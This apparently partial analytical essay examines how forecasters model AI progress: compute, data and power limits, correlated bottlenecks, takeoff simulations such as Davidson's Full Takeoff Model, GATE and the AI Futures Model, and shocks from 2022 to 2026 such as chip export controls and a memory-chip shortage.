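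The effective-compute formula no longer holds once developers have used all the data. In the Chinchilla law, the term B/D^β stops shrinking when the amount of training data, D, stops growing, so no amount of compute brings the loss below E + B/D^β. Epoch AI expects the indexed web to grow by only 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. If training data grew at that rate, developers who kept the ideal balance between parameters and data could increase the compute used in their training runs by about 15% a year, compared with fourfold a year today.

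Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimates that all the data usable by 2030, after allowing for quality and repetition, will be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The high end relies on generous assumptions about how much a language model learns from a second of video.

Developers could make up for a shortage of data by using more compute to generate synthetic data with an existing model. In Epoch AI's rough calculation, generating good enough data takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. If compute grows fourfold a year, that means a delay of six months. A program can test whether generated code runs, but the quality of an essay is much harder to check, and relying too much on model output may degrade the next model. Epoch AI considered the evidence too mixed to include synthetic data in its ranges. Forethought's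 *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that shortages of data would slow AI progress without stopping its acceleration.

Data isn't independent of compute growth and algorithmic progress. Faster compute growth uses up the available human-written text sooner, and if synthetic data works, the supply of data will depend on compute. A stall in data would also look like a stall in algorithms, because most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data.

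### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
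| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | A run of at most nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because their steps happen in sequence. Each step has to pass through every layer of the model, and signals between chips take time, so only a limited number of steps fit into one run. Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. It put the largest feasible run on a single campus with 1 to 5 gigawatts at 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

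Later evidence mostly agrees with these estimates. Epoch AI had assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and chip speed by 44%, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The study estimated that an on-trend training run would need 6 gigawatts of power. A later estimate by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, is 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's projection that the leading supercomputer of mid-2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

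Training runs will probably stop getting longer before the other sources of compute growth end. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, developers do better to start later with newer chips and methods. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Combined with longer runs, this means the largest run one site could support has grown 4.6-fold a year. Once runs stop lengthening, that growth will fall to 3.3-fold a year unless developers combine several sites.

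Moving data within the data centre may also slow training. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, current hardware would spend more time moving data than calculating in runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size of the on-trend run for 2030. The 2030 run would still be possible, but it would get less out of each chip.

### Correlation when the tightest limit decides

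Spare chips are useless without the power to run them, so the feasible run is the *smallest* of the four values. This changes what correlation does. Suppose power and chips each allow either 10²⁸ or 10³⁰ FLOP, with equal probability:

| Power allows | Chips allow | Feasible run | Probability if independent | If correlation is 0.5 | If correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
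| 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 25% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | 25% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Average exponent | | | 28.5 | 28.75 | 29 |

The lowest limit caps the size of a training run, so when one limit is high and the other is low, the extra capacity under the high one goes unused. Positive correlation makes these mismatches rarer, which raises the average run size. If two limits are independent and each allows a large run half the time, both allow it only a quarter of the time. With four such limits, the chance falls to about 6%. Forecasters who treat many positively correlated bottlenecks as independent will therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

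With realistic ranges the effect is smaller. If we treat Epoch AI's ranges for power and chips as 80% intervals of lognormal distributions, the geometric mean of the feasible run is about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP when the two are independent, 1.6 × 10²⁹ at a correlation of 0.5, and 2 × 10²⁹ when they are perfectly correlated. By comparison, the range for power alone spans a factor of 100.

Epoch AI used a normal copula to include correlation in its simulation. It set a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that companies that invest heavily in one would also invest in the other. It set a correlation of 0.7 among the stocks of text, images and video. These coefficients are judgements, and the simulation contains no risk events.

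Two of the correlation coefficients in Epoch AI's published table seem to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that if power or chips are scarce, developers will train for longer to compensate. That implies a negative correlation between the length of training runs and growth in power or chip production, but the table gives 0.5 for both pairs. A positive value widens the forecast range for the size of the largest training run, because long runs then coincide with plentiful power or chips.

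When the tightest limit sets the size of a training run, setbacks do less damage on average if they share a cause. If power and chips start with the same limit and each has a 10% chance of a setback that cuts its limit tenfold, the feasible run shrinks in 19% of cases when the setbacks are independent and in 10% when one event causes both. The run shrinks to a tenth of its planned size in either case, because a second setback doesn't lower the tightest limit any further. In the effective-compute formula, by contrast, a setback in algorithms multiplies the damage from a setback in compute.

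Epoch AI's 2024 study covered what would be technically feasible but left open whether anyone would pay for it. A developer's budget is a further limit, and it affects the others because it also funds the power plants and chips of later years. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considers the trends feasible to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not continue, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. A loss of investor confidence would cut budgets within months, but power and chip capacity already under construction would keep arriving for several years.

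## Simulations in which drivers feed back on one another

AI systems already write code for the companies that build them. If they take over more of the research, the drivers stop being separate trends. Better algorithms produce more capable systems, which speed up research into algorithms and chips, and that research produces still more capable systems. Three published models simulate this loop, and the drivers move together in all of them, though the reasons differ from model to model.

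Modellers can make drivers dependent in a simulation in three ways. They can write equations in which one driver helps determine another, or in which a third quantity affects both. They can draw uncertain parameters with a chosen correlation, as cost engineers do with a correlation matrix. They can also include an event that changes several drivers in the runs where it occurs.

A simulation's equations can make its outputs strongly correlated even when its inputs are independent. Suppose that software efficiency would grow by 0.3 or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without AI help, and hardware by 0.1 or 0.2, and that AI help multiplies both rates by 1 or by 2. The simulation draws each of these three values independently, with even odds. Software growth and hardware growth then have a correlation of 0.54, because they share the multiplier. A modeller who also correlates the two starting rates,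 on the grounds that AI will speed up both kinds of research, counts the same cause twice.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long takeoff would last. He defines takeoff as the time from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. AI counts as able to automate a task if a business would profit from giving the task to AI and could reorganise its work to do so within a year. The milestones therefore concern what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to actually automate the tasks.

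The model advances in steps of time. It tracks capital, hardware efficiency, software efficiency (Davidson's term for algorithmic efficiency), the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can automate. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the result depends on how much AI can automate. Labour and general productivity follow preset paths. A step goes roughly like this:

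1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Read off the share of tasks that AI trained with this much effective compute can automate.
3. Add the AI workers to the human ones, both in research and in the rest of the economy.
4. Work out how much the research improves software and hardware, and how much the larger economy spends on training. Start again with the new values.

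Davidson estimated the returns to research from historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research gave about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research gave about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The software figure is shaky because he assumed that efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, following Cotra's cautious forecast, although most measurements at the time gave a doubling time of one or two years.

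How much AI speeds up research depends on the tasks it can't do. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Adding a large number of AI workers can increase this multiplier to as much as 1/(1 − x)³, using Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by between 2 and 8.

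Even the lower figure shortens takeoff a lot. Let r be the share of tasks not yet automated, which falls from 0.8 to 0 during takeoff, and suppose it would fall at a speed of 1 without AI help. Takeoff then lasts 0.8 units of time. If AI help multiplies the speed by 1/r, a small distance dr takes only r × dr to cover, and takeoff lasts

∫₀^0.8 r dr = 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units

That is shorter by a factor of 2.5, and Davidson's full simulation gives nearly the same ratio. With his best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment grows and about five years if AI helps.

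Davidson's model also assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Growth in the labour and capital behind hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in software research staff rises from 20% to 25%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. This wake-up resembles a shared event because it moves several drivers at once. However, the model doesn't assign it a separate probability. It happens in every simulation run that reaches the threshold, and it can only speed up progress.

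### How the 10,000 runs were drawn

According to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI coded the model and ran it on 10,000 random samples of its inputs. For nearly every input, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. According to a footnote in the version published by Open Philanthropy, half the samples fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale within each range. The exception is the amount of compute needed for full automation, which is drawn from a slightly altered version of Cotra's distribution.

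Under that rule, no draw can fall outside the range. But the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside it. The published medians also differ. Davidson gives 2043 for full automation and 2.9 years for takeoff, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years, perhaps from another version of the model. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but anyone studying the tails would need to know which rule the code follows.

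Davidson did correlate the inputs. The code takes rank correlations, which measure whether high draws of one input go with high draws of another, whatever the shapes of their distributions, and users can edit them. Davidson lists three as the most important:

- Growth in AI investment in one area has a strong correlation with growth in the others. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research usually does too.
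- The compute needed for full automation has a medium correlation with the "effective FLOP gap", the distance in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. His best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms for full automation and a gap of four orders of magnitude.
- Lower requirements for full automation go with faster growth in investment, again with medium strength, because investment then starts from a lower base.

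Correlation among investments widens the range of results, as it does for cost items. Drawing high requirements together with wide gaps should widen the range of takeoff lengths but narrow the range of arrival dates. For a given requirement, a wide gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive earlier, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of compute. Consistent with this, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from three to six orders of magnitude in Davidson's scenarios delayed full automation by 12 years, from 2038 to 2050. The same change in the requirement delayed Cotra's forecast by 19 years.

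A plausibility check added further correlation. Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. In those cases, Davidson and Epoch AI redrew the inputs but kept the requirement for full automation. This removed combinations of low requirements and wide gaps, which made the two more closely correlated and cut the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The check is sensible, but Davidson and Epoch AI did not choose how much correlation it added.

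In another footnote in the Open Philanthropy version, Davidson says he thinks he set the correlations too high, which makes extreme outcomes too common. The hard limits on each input have the opposite effect, he adds, but nobody knows whether the two errors cancel.

The simulation gave these results, with Davidson's own adjusted view of takeoff in the last row:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
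|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Takeoff in the simulation | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Takeoff after adjustments | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

Davidson added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capabilities might jump, which his smooth equations can't produce. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for collecting data, putting AI to work in research and moving staff to new tasks. The median hardly changed, but the range widened at both ends. He made no allowance for an unusually large, deliberate slowdown over safety, so the adjusted figures omit one of the most obvious events that could affect several drivers at once.

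To find the most important inputs, he moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. The requirement for full automation affected takeoff most, followed by the gap and by how much faster research goes when more people work on it. In a separate simulation with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median year of full automation came forward to 2034 and median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

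Epoch AI itself calls the one-at-a-time analysis superficial, and the analysis also ignores the correlations. Under Davidson's assumptions, a low requirement usually comes with a narrow gap and fast-growing investment, both of which shorten takeoff. Varying only the requirement therefore probably understates its effect.

The dates from Davidson's model are more outdated than its method. AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with updated inputs the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

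### GATE

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment grows at rates that Davidson chose. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates investment instead. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to get the most value from consumption over time. The planner can invest in computing hardware, hardware research, software research or ordinary capital.

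The model has seven state variables (the quantities it carries from one moment to the next): labour, ordinary capital, the stock of computing hardware, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, the largest training run and total effective compute. Investment adds effective compute, which allows bigger training runs and more copies of the finished AI. These automate more tasks and raise output. Higher output makes more investment possible and strengthens the incentive to invest.

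In this model, software and hardware efficiency each follow the same kind of equation as algorithms do in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with research spending in place of compute for experiments. Spending is the only research input, so AI speeds up research by making the economy richer and research more worthwhile. AI Futures Project instead describes this model as splitting research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, but AI replaces researchers one task at a time only in the Full Takeoff Model, not in this one.

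Software and hardware improvements also reach the world's stock of compute at different speeds, because better software makes every existing chip more useful while better hardware only improves chips bought from then on. *GATE* expresses this as

change in C = C × growth rate of S − δ × C + I × H × S

Here C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, δ is the share of hardware lost each year to wear and obsolescence (about 30%), I is investment in new hardware after allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly, and H is the computing capacity that one dollar buys.

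Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, loses 30% of its stock each year and spends enough to buy 50 new units a year. After one year it has 120. If software efficiency doubles at the start, those 120 units do the work of 240. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, the same money buys 100 new units and the total is 170, only 42% more than without the improvement. The gain from better hardware reaches 76% after three years.

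Most forecasts start from a simple product in which doubling either driver has the same immediate effect. This still holds for a developer who trains on newly bought chips. Worldwide, however, a halt in chip progress would slow the growth of effective compute gradually, while a halt in algorithmic progress would slow it immediately.

The planner also pays more per unit for expanding quickly, since chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. Let u be the hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock, multiplied by a time constant in years. Relative to very slow expansion, each unit costs

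((1 + u)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × u)

Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With an illustrative χ of 3 and a time constant of one year, increasing the stock by 50% in a year costs about 1.6 times as much per unit as expanding slowly, and increasing it by 200% costs 4.3 times as much.

A surge of spending lowers the number of FLOP a dollar buys now, but the research it funds raises that number later. The equations therefore produce a negative correlation between spending and price-performance over months and a positive one over years, and a single coefficient in a correlation matrix can't represent both.

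*GATE* uses Davidson's gap to model how compute leads to automation. Above a threshold, the share of tasks AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Developers can partly make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained model more compute per task. In Epoch AI's example, a 10³⁰ FLOP run whose model can use 100 times as much compute per task achieves as much as a 10³¹ FLOP run.

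Users set the inputs themselves or choose a preset, such as the median, 5th or 95th percentile of every input. The 5th and 95th percentile presets have the same problem as the conservative and aggressive versions of Cotra's forecast, since they assume that the errors in all the inputs occur together. With ten independent inputs, the chance of all ten reaching their 95th percentile would be about one in ten trillion.

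The AI Futures Project reports that, with median inputs, the model reaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2034. That date comes from one set of inputs and may not be the median of all possible results. For example, Davidson's best guesses gave a takeoff of five years, while the median of the simulation was about three.

Two optional additions to *GATE* come closer to modeling a shared cause. One makes the planner undervalue research, as private companies might if competitors copy their discoveries. A single parameter reduces the perceived benefit of both hardware and software research, so changing it moves both drivers in the same direction.

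The other addition makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible curves, some of which level off before AI can do everything, and rules them out as evidence arrives. This uncertainty lowers investment at first. But the true curve always reaches full automation, so everything the planner learns is good news. Users therefore can't simulate investors who expected full automation and then come to doubt it, which is how an investment slump would probably begin.

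Epoch AI acknowledges that the model omits the supply and quality of data and treats an algorithmic improvement as equally useful at every scale. It also warns that a planner who sees all the benefits of research will invest more than real markets would, a bias the first addition is meant to correct.

### The AI Futures Model

The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 focuses on research inside the leading AI company and divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, AI that can replace all of the company's programmers. The second ends with AI that also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The third leads to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

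The main quantities that change over time are the company's compute, its human staff, the efficiency of its software, the share of coding that AI does and the quality of AI's research taste. Automated coding lets the company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Both make software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so improves coding and taste again. The limited supply of compute for experiments slows this feedback. Once coding is fast and cheap, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the experiments still need chips.

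The modellers estimate when the first stage will end by guessing how long a time horizon an automated coder would need and extending METR's trend to that length. Three factors alter this simple extrapolation. Limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy slow the growth of compute and staff, while AI's contribution to research speeds progress up. Horizons may also grow faster than exponentially, because a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach.

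The median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than in the same group's AI 2027 timelines model. In a comparison where the difference was five years, slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year, and treating experiment compute as an input to research accounted for about another year.

After research is fully automated, the pace of progress depends on b, the ratio of the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took. This ratio was about 0.7 in the AI 2027 model and is 1.2 in the new model's median case if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. In practice, growing compute and better coding would shorten the 13 years.

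AI Futures Project found that b was below 0.7 in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a "superhuman coder" arrived in 2027. A superhuman coder can do the work of a company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. Since a low b means faster progress after that point, early arrival and fast later progress are correlated. By Bayes' rule, arrival in 2027 is about 2.6 times as likely in runs with b below 0.7 as in other runs. If 10% of runs had a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, for example, 3.5% of all runs would have both that arrival date and a b below 0.7, compared with 1.7% if the two were independent.

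The modellers give two reasons for the link, each a different source of correlation. First, some inputs increase AI's contribution to research both before and after the superhuman coder, so the equations connect early arrival with fast progress. Second, the modellers imposed a correlation between the inputs that determine how quickly coding improves and those that determine how quickly research taste improves. The rise from 17% to 35% combines both effects. Rerunning the model with the imposed correlation set to zero would separate them.

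Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts the link is right. He argues that progress could be extremely fast after a late arrival of the automated coder, because companies will have accumulated huge amounts of compute by then and because the first methods to succeed may be inefficient, leaving more room for quick improvement.

Davidson's model connects early arrival with fast takeoff because training runs can still grow quickly. If advanced AI is easy to build, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cross much of the gap by using a larger share. Kokotajlo's argument depends instead on how much compute has already accumulated. Both effects may be real, and it's unclear which is larger.

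The AI Futures Model has no separate equation for data. The modellers implicitly assume that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so the two are perfectly correlated. The model therefore cannot simulate developers running out of good text while algorithms keep improving. This is a large simplification, given the evidence that better data explains much of what forecasters usually count as algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, guesses that including data would delay the milestones a little, at least where synthetic data is a poor substitute.

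In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown model mistakes and data shortages, and raised his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. He had made a similar correction to the AI 2027 model and thinks that correction improved his forecast.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave an automated coder in 2029. That date depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. It moved to 2034 with exponential growth at the long-run rate, and to 2030 with exponential growth at the faster recent rate, a doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but spread his probabilities more widely in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2050.

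Lifland moved the model's dates later but forecast faster progress after the automated coder. He raised the chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He did so mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Adjusting the dates and the speeds separately doesn't specify how they are related. Lifland gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2032, and superintelligence a 60% chance of following within three years. The probability that both happen could then be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Each run of the simulation has both a date and a speed, so the runs give a joint probability, but it no longer applies once someone has changed the two distributions by hand. Someone planning for an early and very fast transition needs that joint probability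 more than either of the separate ones.

### Adding a shared event to the loop

| | Produced by the equations | Imposed on the inputs | Shared events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI speeds up hardware research, software research and economic growth | Rank correlations, mainly among investment growth, the requirement and the gap | None drawn at random; the "wake-up" follows from a threshold |
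| GATE | Output pays for all the drivers; fast expansion makes hardware more expensive | None described with its modules | None |
| AI Futures Model | Coding and research taste speed up software progress | Between coding and research-taste inputs | None described; compute and staff growth slow along projected paths |

None of the three descriptions includes a market crash, export ban or war that occurs in only some runs. Kokotajlo raises a similar idea when he asks whether modellers should give new AI methods a yearly chance of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. Such an event would be easy to add to a simulation, but its probability would be a guess.

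One advantage of a model with feedback is that modellers may only have to specify an event's first effect. If a chip shortage reduces the compute for experiments in the AI Futures Model, the equations calculate how much software progress slows as a result. But modellers would have to enter both effects of an event that directly affects two drivers, such as a financial crash that might cut chip orders and research staff at once.

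A small example shows how feedback changes the damage. Take Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude and let the automated share of tasks rise evenly from 20% to 100% across it. Physical compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and software efficiency by 0.2, before any help from AI. AI help then multiplies software growth by 1/r, where r is again the share of tasks not yet automated, and leaves compute growth alone. These rates are illustrative. An event at the start halves one or both of them until AI has crossed the gap:

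| Growth that halves | Years to cross without AI help | Years to cross with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Physical compute | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Software efficiency | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Both | 16.0 | 9.1 |

Without AI help, a slowdown in compute reduces growth more than a slowdown in software, because compute contributes more of the growth. With AI help, software contributes most of the growth and its slowdown becomes the larger risk, so a forecaster who ranked the two risks by each driver's past contribution would put them in the wrong order.

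A shared event can still cause a long delay when drivers feed back on one another. With AI help, the two slowdowns cause delays of 1.2 and 2.0 years when they occur separately, but a delay of 4.6 years when one event causes both, well above the 3.2-year sum.

In the table, a compute slowdown does not affect software research. But if that research needs experiments in proportion to its progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a lasting chip shortage eventually halves the growth rates of both compute and software, and crossing the gap takes closer to nine years than six.

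## Events that hit several drivers at once, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, AI developers have been through several events of the kind that these simulations leave out. Five have fairly clear dates:

| Event | Start | End | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports to China | 2022 | Still in force, after several changes | Hardware available to Chinese developers |
| Arrival of reasoning models | September 2024 | Permanent | Algorithms |
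| Memory-chip shortage | September 2025 | Banks expect it to last until 2028 | Hardware prices, for all buyers |
| Texas pause on grid approvals | 3 August 2026 | No sign of an end by 28 November | Power for new data centres |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Summer 2026 | 1 October 2026 at OpenAI | Research and training at two companies |

### Chip export controls

The export controls are hard to describe with one probability and one duration because US policy kept changing. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the later changes. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case, with a cap on exports at half the quantity shipped to US customers and a 25% tariff. By 11 May, the department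 had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies linked to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

Many of these chips never reached mainland China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Nvidia had delivered nothing to the ten companies with US permission, and that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Either government could block the trade, so a forecaster who modelled only US policy would have expected too many chips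 to arrive.

The controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to use chips more efficiently, and their models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. The table takes the best Chinese model at four dates and uses Epoch AI's capability index to find when a frontier model first scored at least as high:

| Chinese model | Released | Index score | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
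| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag hasn't grown steadily, but the controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. Nor does the lag show that greater efficiency made up for having fewer chips. Kimi K3 was about five points behind the leading model of the time. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, with their average value for k, that is equivalent to the leading model having a little over four times as much effective compute. The gap in hardware looks wider. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's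 largest AI data centre, a 14-fold difference. If those two sites were typical of what each side's developers could use, Chinese algorithms would have to be about three times as efficient as the leading American ones.

More likely, Chinese developers have had access to more compute than that comparison implies. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 16 November the US government moved to limit exports to foreign data centres that plan to offer them such access. Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

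The controls may even help developers outside China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no loss, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, the rule moves chips from Chinese developers to others and hardly changes the world total. Forecasters would then need to treat the rule as raising the global frontier but lowering Chinese capability.

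### Reasoning models

The largest measured effect of the five events came from a favourable one, OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The change was partly a jump and partly a steeper slope. On the day of the release, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old line is extended to September 2026, the gap grows to about 20 points, or three years of progress at that rate. This gap probably overstates the effect of reasoning models, because developers would have put more work into the older kind of model if reasoning models had failed.

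The timing is also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Reasoning models are a good explanation for most of the acceleration, but something else may have started it.

Reasoning models are an algorithmic improvement, but they also affected hardware because running them takes more compute and memory. According to TrendForce, a market research firm quoted in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), AI's expansion from training into inference led cloud companies to buy a much wider range of memory, which drove up prices. Reasoning models were probably one of several causes, so an algorithmic gain in 2024 probably helped make hardware more expensive in 2025 and 2026.

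### The memory-chip shortage

Forecasters underestimated this shock even after it had begun. In September 2025 the trade publication DigiTimes estimated that contract prices for memory and storage chips would rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NAND and DRAM prices surge by up to 20%* (2025). Prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers and servers, rose 45% to 50% that quarter. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 55% to 60% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Less than a month later it raised that forecast to 90% to 95%, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026).

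By September 2026, the contract price of one common memory chip had risen from $8.70 to $48 in eleven months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) reports that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, so buyers other than AI data centers bore part of the adjustment.

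Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the shortage raised the cost of a training run, but a rough one can be calculated. Suppose each AI chip comes with 128 gigabytes of ordinary server memory and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the faster kind mounted next to the processor. The ordinary memory consists of 64 of those common chips and now costs about $2,500 more. If the price of high-bandwidth memory doubled from $2 to $4 per gigabit, that would add another $4,600. Together, these increases would add about 14% to the cost of a chip that is $50,000 including its share of the server and network. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, that equals about five months of hardware progress.

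The true figure may well be lower. TrendForce says long-term contracts cap the price of almost half the memory customers buy, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026). A fivefold rise in the price of a component therefore raises training costs only modestly, and a forecaster who applied that rise to the whole hardware driver would greatly overestimate the increase.

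Financiarul's *Memoria DDR4 s-a scumpit cu 24% în contracte* (2026) reports an estimate by Citi that the DRAM shortage will continue into 2028 and be worst in the last quarter of 2027, when demand will exceed supply by 13.9%. The chairman of Transcend, which makes memory products, expects prices to level off, but TrendForce warned in November that price increases could speed up again.

AI spending caused much of this shortage. Shortages of this kind are more likely when spending is growing fast, whereas an earthquake at a chip factory could happen in any year. In a simulation, the probability of such a shortage should therefore depend on spending.

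### The pause in Texas

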